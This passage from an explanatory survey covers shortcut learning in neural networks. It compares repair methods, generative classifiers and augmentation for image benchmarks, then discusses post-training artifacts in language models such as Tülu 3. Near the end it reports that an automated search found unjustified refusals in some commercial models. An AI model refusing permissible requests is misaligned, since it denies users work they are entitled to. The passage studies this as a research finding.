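Medical images contain similar shortcuts. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung were taken after treatment and show a chest drain. A network can learn to detect the drain and then miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't been treated yet.

A failure alone does not show what caused it. A network might misclassify a cow on a beach because it relied on grass, because sand disturbs neurons that also respond to cows, or because it has seen too few kinds of cow photograph. Researchers therefore built benchmarks with known shortcuts, such as Waterbirds, where water birds on land make up about 1% of the training images but 11% of the test images.

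Waterbirds changes the mixture of birds and backgrounds, but contains no new kind of either. Other benchmarks, such as Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) and iWildCam (wildlife from new cameras), use shifts that occurred naturally. Planting a shortcut lets researchers measure how much accuracy a network loses by relying on it. But they choose the shortcut's strength, so the size of that loss is weak evidence about natural failures.

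### Repairing a trained network

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five ways of repairing a network that relies on a shortcut. The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights on nine small training sets, each with one main shortcut. In one task, the network had to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In others, the shortcut was a watermark that accompanied smiling faces, or a stain colour that accompanied tumours. Eight of the sets had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups.

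On seven of the nine sets, the unrepaired network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions to the shortcut. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was between 1% and 42%. The patch model predicts this pattern when a network learns the shortcut first and then memorises the exceptions.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on new images, averaged over the nine sets. The first column of figures is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

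| Method | What it does | Average of groups | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from one layer | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | 78.9 | 60.5 |
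| CFKD | Adds images in which only the shortcut has changed | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses a generative model to alter each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This gives the network examples that the original data lacked, in which the spurious feature and the class don't go together.

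The setup of the comparison favours CFKD. Bender helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Deep Feature Reweighting had only 32 images on eight of the datasets, and the network had usually fitted these images already, so they produced almost no gradient. On one version of Camelyon17, CFKD reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

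On one version of the red-square task, the network's earlier layers must have held enough information about the square, the true feature. Delzer and Bender's version of CFKD retrained only the last layer, yet it raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. Deep Feature Reweighting, which also retrains only the last layer, raised it to just 52.1%. A shortage of useful images explains this poor result better than Delzer and Bender's suggestion that retraining only the last layer may be too restrictive for such simple features.

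Repairs of this kind change how a network uses features it already has. They can show that a shortcut caused the failure, but not that the network relied on the shortcut because it learned that feature faster. They are also hard to apply when nobody has labelled the shortcut. Four of the five methods need such labels for at least some images, and an automatic tool for finding them gave usable results on only five of the nine sets. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds that the gains from such methods do not necessarily last under a genuine distribution shift.

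Boland and colleagues intervene during training instead. They train a teacher on a small, clean set of medical images, then train a student on a large set that contains a shortcut, while making it match the teacher's predictions at several layers. In many cases the student did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut, even on out-of-distribution images. That comparison separates the harm done by the shortcut from everything else that makes the new images difficult.

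### Classifiers that model the whole input

A standard classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image, and it can label a cow from the grass alone. A generative classifier learns how probable the image is under each label and picks the label with the highest probability for that image. To do this well, it has to model both the cow and the grass. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained generative classifiers from random weights, using diffusion models for images and a transformer for text.

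The table shows accuracy in per cent. The shifted test uses the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour) and CivilComments (toxic comments), data from a new hospital for Camelyon17, and the worst region in a later period for FMoW (satellite images). The middle column gives the best result among three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Dataset | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, shifted test | Best of three remedies, shifted test | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, shifted test |
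| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Li and colleagues also measured the gradient during training, which few studies of OOD accuracy do. On CivilComments, the standard classifier's gradient quickly vanished for comments that fitted the shortcut, while for comments that didn't, it started high and then decayed. The generative classifier's gradient was similar for both groups and rose slightly over training. The standard classifier's results are direct evidence of gradient starvation, and it also had lower accuracy on the worst group.

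However, the gradient covers all the weights together, so it does not show how fast the network learned any particular feature. Another experiment suggests that a network can have a steady gradient and learn many features, yet still rely on the shortcut to predict the label. Li and colleagues trained one transformer to predict both the text of a comment and its label. Predicting the text kept pushing it to learn every feature, but its worst-group accuracy was only 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for the same architecture trained on labels alone and 61.4% for the generative classifier.

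A generative classifier can give a shortcut much less weight than the true feature. Suppose the true feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut is always +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, weights each of these features by the difference between its class averages, divided by its variance within a class. The true feature's weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut averages ±0.8 with a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, which is 5% of the true feature's weight.

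If the standard deviation of the true feature rises to 0.6, the shortcut gets 80% as much weight as the true feature. In simulations with that value, Li and colleagues found that the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. The generative method avoids shortcuts that sometimes fail, but it would rely completely on a watermark that always matched the label, because the watermark would have no variance within a class.

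In the image experiments, the generative model also differed from the standard networks in architecture. It had 395 million parameters, while the smallest standard network had 26 million. Larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone probably does not explain the generative model's advantage.

### Augmentation aimed at the shortcut

Augmentation can change how well a single feature predicts the label. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, point out that a background is not entirely spurious. The number of trees in front of a wildlife camera is irrelevant, but the habitat helps identify an animal, because wild elephants live in savannas and not in Guatemalan forests. Their targeted augmentation changes only the irrelevant part. For iWildCam, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera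 that had also recorded the species. For Camelyon17, they varied the stain colours, and for birdsong recordings, they pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region.

Targeted augmentation did better than ordinary augmentation and methods meant to make the network ignore every difference between cameras, hospitals or microphones. It reached an F1 score of 36.5 on new cameras, compared with 33.3 for the best alternative, and 37.8 on new microphones, compared with 31.8. On the new hospital, it raised accuracy from 75.3% to 90.5%. Several ordinary augmentations helped by smaller amounts, while some, including Mixup and CutMix, lowered performance.

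F1 scores were higher when the augmentation kept the habitat. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.7. Pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region lowered the bird-call score from 37.8 to 33.7, although the score on familiar microphones hardly changed.

These results suggest that targeted augmentation leaves most of the performance gap between familiar and new data in place. Without augmentation, the wildlife classifier scored 46.5 on familiar cameras and 30.2 on new ones, a gap of 16.3 points. With targeted augmentation, the gap was 13.7 points. For birdsong, it shrank from 42.2 points to 37.8. Some of the remaining gap may come from a different mix of species in the new recordings.

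Gao and colleagues explain the failure by a lack of coverage. With few cameras, irrelevant details of the background coincide with certain species by chance. They analyse a linear model trained on D cameras, where p is the number of dimensions in which cameras differ. Let E be the extra error of a model that ignores all of those dimensions, including the habitat. If D is less than p, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

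E × (1 − D/p).

With 101 cameras and 505 dimensions, this bound is 80% of E, no matter how many photographs each camera takes. Flips and other ordinary augmentations do not improve it. With targeted augmentation, the model has only the useful dimensions to learn, and once there are enough cameras, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, where D is the number of cameras.

The theorem concerns the best fit to the training data, not the order in which a model learns features, so it would predict a benefit from targeted augmentation even if a network learned all features at the same speed. Memorisation does contribute to the failure when data are scarce. In simulations with 5,000 examples, ordinary augmentation reduced the error on new domains by making noise harder to memorise, but with 100,000 examples it did not help.

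Boland and colleagues warn that random augmentation of medical images can cover the small sign of disease that the network needs, without systematically countering a particular shortcut.

### Selective mixing and generated backgrounds

LISA (Yao et al., 2022) mixes images of the same class from different settings. A blend of a water bird on a lake and a water bird in a forest is still a water bird, but its background is much less predictive of the label. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) describes a system that finds the animal, cuts it out and uses a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds for it.

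The network, which starts from ImageNet weights, then learns to give similar representations to the same animal on different backgrounds. A final stage applies Group DRO. The researchers tested the method on three datasets in July 2026. In MetaShift, the training images show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and the test images show both with shelves. The third dataset, a part of NICO++, has foxes and wolves in four settings, with test images in autumn scenes and dim light. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

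| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 59.8 | 81.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Generated backgrounds, full method | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

LISA improved results on two datasets and slightly worsened them on the third. The full method with generated backgrounds clearly outperformed the others in the table only on MetaShift.

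In the original Waterbirds training set, about 95% of water birds and 5% of land birds are on water, a difference of 0.90. Augmentation adds four copies of each image, two with water backgrounds and two with land backgrounds, which brings the shares to 59% and 41%, a difference of 0.18. The network should then learn the background shortcut about five times more slowly, according to the speed formula for shortcuts, provided that the generated lakes and forests resemble the real ones.

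Yadav and colleagues did not measure how much of the failure this explains, and their results do not isolate it. When they skipped the stage that aligns representations and applied Group DRO directly to the enlarged dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, compared with 91.6% for Group DRO without any generated images. Making the background less predictive was therefore not enough to beat a good method for reweighting the existing photographs. They also did not compare their method with ordinary augmentation, so the study cannot show how much the choice of backgrounds matters.

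### Traces of the camera

The closest study to the full test involves a shortcut that people can hardly see. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, such as the patterns produced by JPEG compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues found that networks learn these traces because different subjects tend to be photographed with different equipment and settings. For instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

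To test this, they linked JPEG compression settings to classes in ImageNet and varied the strength of the link. They defined 22 settings and randomly assigned one to each class. They compressed each image using its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

As p rose, the network's features revealed the JPEG setting more clearly, and the setting interfered more with recognising objects. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the link was weak but fell when it was strong. Accuracy on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images rose with p, confirming that the network was using the compression traces.

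In the patch model, a larger p would make the network learn the traces faster. But Stojnić and colleagues examined only trained networks, which would also give more weight to a more reliable cue, however fast they had learned it. They also measured where in the network this reliance builds up. In an ordinary network, the traces were clear in the early layers and faded in the later ones, but with a strong link they stayed clear throughout. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) similarly found that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut, while deep layers mostly lose the true feature.

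Stojnić and colleagues also weakened the traces, this time in the original ImageNet, with augmentations that blurred images, changed their colours or converted them to grey. The network became much less sensitive to the traces, and its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted images, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Some of this gain may have nothing to do with cameras, because a network trained on grey and blurred images also learns to do without colour and fine texture, which helps with sketches.

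A narrower intervention supports their explanation better. They added a linear layer to several large pretrained models and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. This often improved accuracy on the same three OOD tests, with the largest gains in the models most sensitive to the traces, but it sometimes lowered accuracy in less sensitive models, such as DINOv2. Hiding the JPEG setting also hid traces of resizing and of the camera model. On UrbanCars, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut often increased the harm from another.

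JPEG traces alone probably explain little of an ordinary network's failure on new images, although other traces add to their effect. In the original ImageNet, the link between JPEG settings and classes is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), weaker than the planted links that noticeably reduced accuracy.

### Why one cause is not enough

An augmentation that varies the background can raise OOD accuracy in several ways. It slows the learning of the shortcut, shows the network a wider range of backgrounds, and can prevent feature contamination, in which neurons learn background features that have no link to the label. If accuracy rises after training on random backgrounds, we cannot tell from the rise alone which of these effects was responsible.

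In the distillation experiment, some networks matched CLIP on ordinary photographs but not on shifted ones, which suggests that the failure has causes other than the training labels. Broad pretraining often improves robustness more than any of the interventions above. On Waterbirds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% from random weights in the experiments with generative classifiers, and 70.8% from ImageNet weights in the experiments with generated backgrounds. The setups differ in other ways, but this 39-point difference is larger than the 22 points that Yadav and colleagues then gained with their full method.

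The same holds for natural shifts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model without targeted augmentation, it scored 43.5 on new wildlife cameras and 96.0% on the new hospital. Their smaller networks scored 36.5 and 90.5% even with targeted augmentation. Adding the augmentation to CLIP raised its scores by 2.0 points on the cameras and 1.1 on the hospital.

Much of this advantage comes from pretraining data that already includes the new kinds of images, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found when they trained CLIP without drawings or paintings. Pretraining can also change how quickly a network learns each feature. In the patch model with the cubic activation, a network that already responds ten times as strongly to a bird's shape will learn it ten times sooner, possibly before the background. But the network also learns about lakes and forests during pretraining, so pretraining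 does not always speed up learning the bird more than learning the background.

### Evidence from language models

Companies turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on collections of example conversations, with each collection meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn accidental patterns in these collections. They traced several failures of one model, Tülu 3, to their source in its training data, which its developers have published.

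One collection of training examples teaches the model to correct users who are wrong. It includes about 250 questions about false inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because the question had the same form. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these examples. Removing them, or adding similar questions about true inventions, made the model less likely to reject true facts, while it still rejected more than 90% of false ones. This remedy is the same as balancing a shortcut between two classes of image, and its success shows that the imbalance caused the failure. However, they compared only finished models, so they did not test the role of learning speed.

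The style of a question can also reduce accuracy. In one collection of Tülu 3's mathematics training data, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the rest of the mathematics data. In the same collection, 65% of the answers call a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 cannot run the package, so it sometimes makes up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also rewrote 1,500 reasoning problems in the style of Tülu's data-extraction exercises. Tülu's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2, was hardly affected.

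They also searched for similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. An automated search found unjustified refusals easily in some models, including GPT-5.1, and rarely in Claude Opus 4.5. These failures usually persisted after small changes in wording. But the search was designed to find failures, so its success rate does not show how often ordinary users encounter them. The companies' training data are also private, so the kind of causal test used on Tülu 3 isn't possible for these models.

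A shortcut can also make a language model give confident answers about facts that were not in its training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the attribute was random. They trained language models on half of these people and asked about others who were not in the training data.

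Some methods for detecting made-up answers worked well when ρ was zero, but most failed when it was 0.9, including those that measure the model's confidence and those that read its internal activations. Training the models to say "I don't know" also became less effective. Larger models were no better, but the comparison covered only models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models have.

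In the patch model's terms, a surname recurs across many people, but the network has to memorise each person's birthplace separately. Wang and colleagues prove a related result, that a kernel method can fit every noisy training example and still make confident predictions for new inputs where the association is strong. In their proof, the association holds for 99% of those inputs, so the confidence is mostly justified. A language model goes wrong when it presents a good guess about an unknown person as knowledge.

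Their evidence from large models is less direct. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models on factual questions, and used Wikipedia to measure overlap, meaning how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same articles. The greater the overlap, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the questions with the greatest overlap. But overlap is only a stand-in for a spurious association, and nobody varied it in training. In the controlled experiment, the unknown people had the same distribution of names as the known ones, so that experiment shows how a shortcut produces confident errors without any shift in the data.
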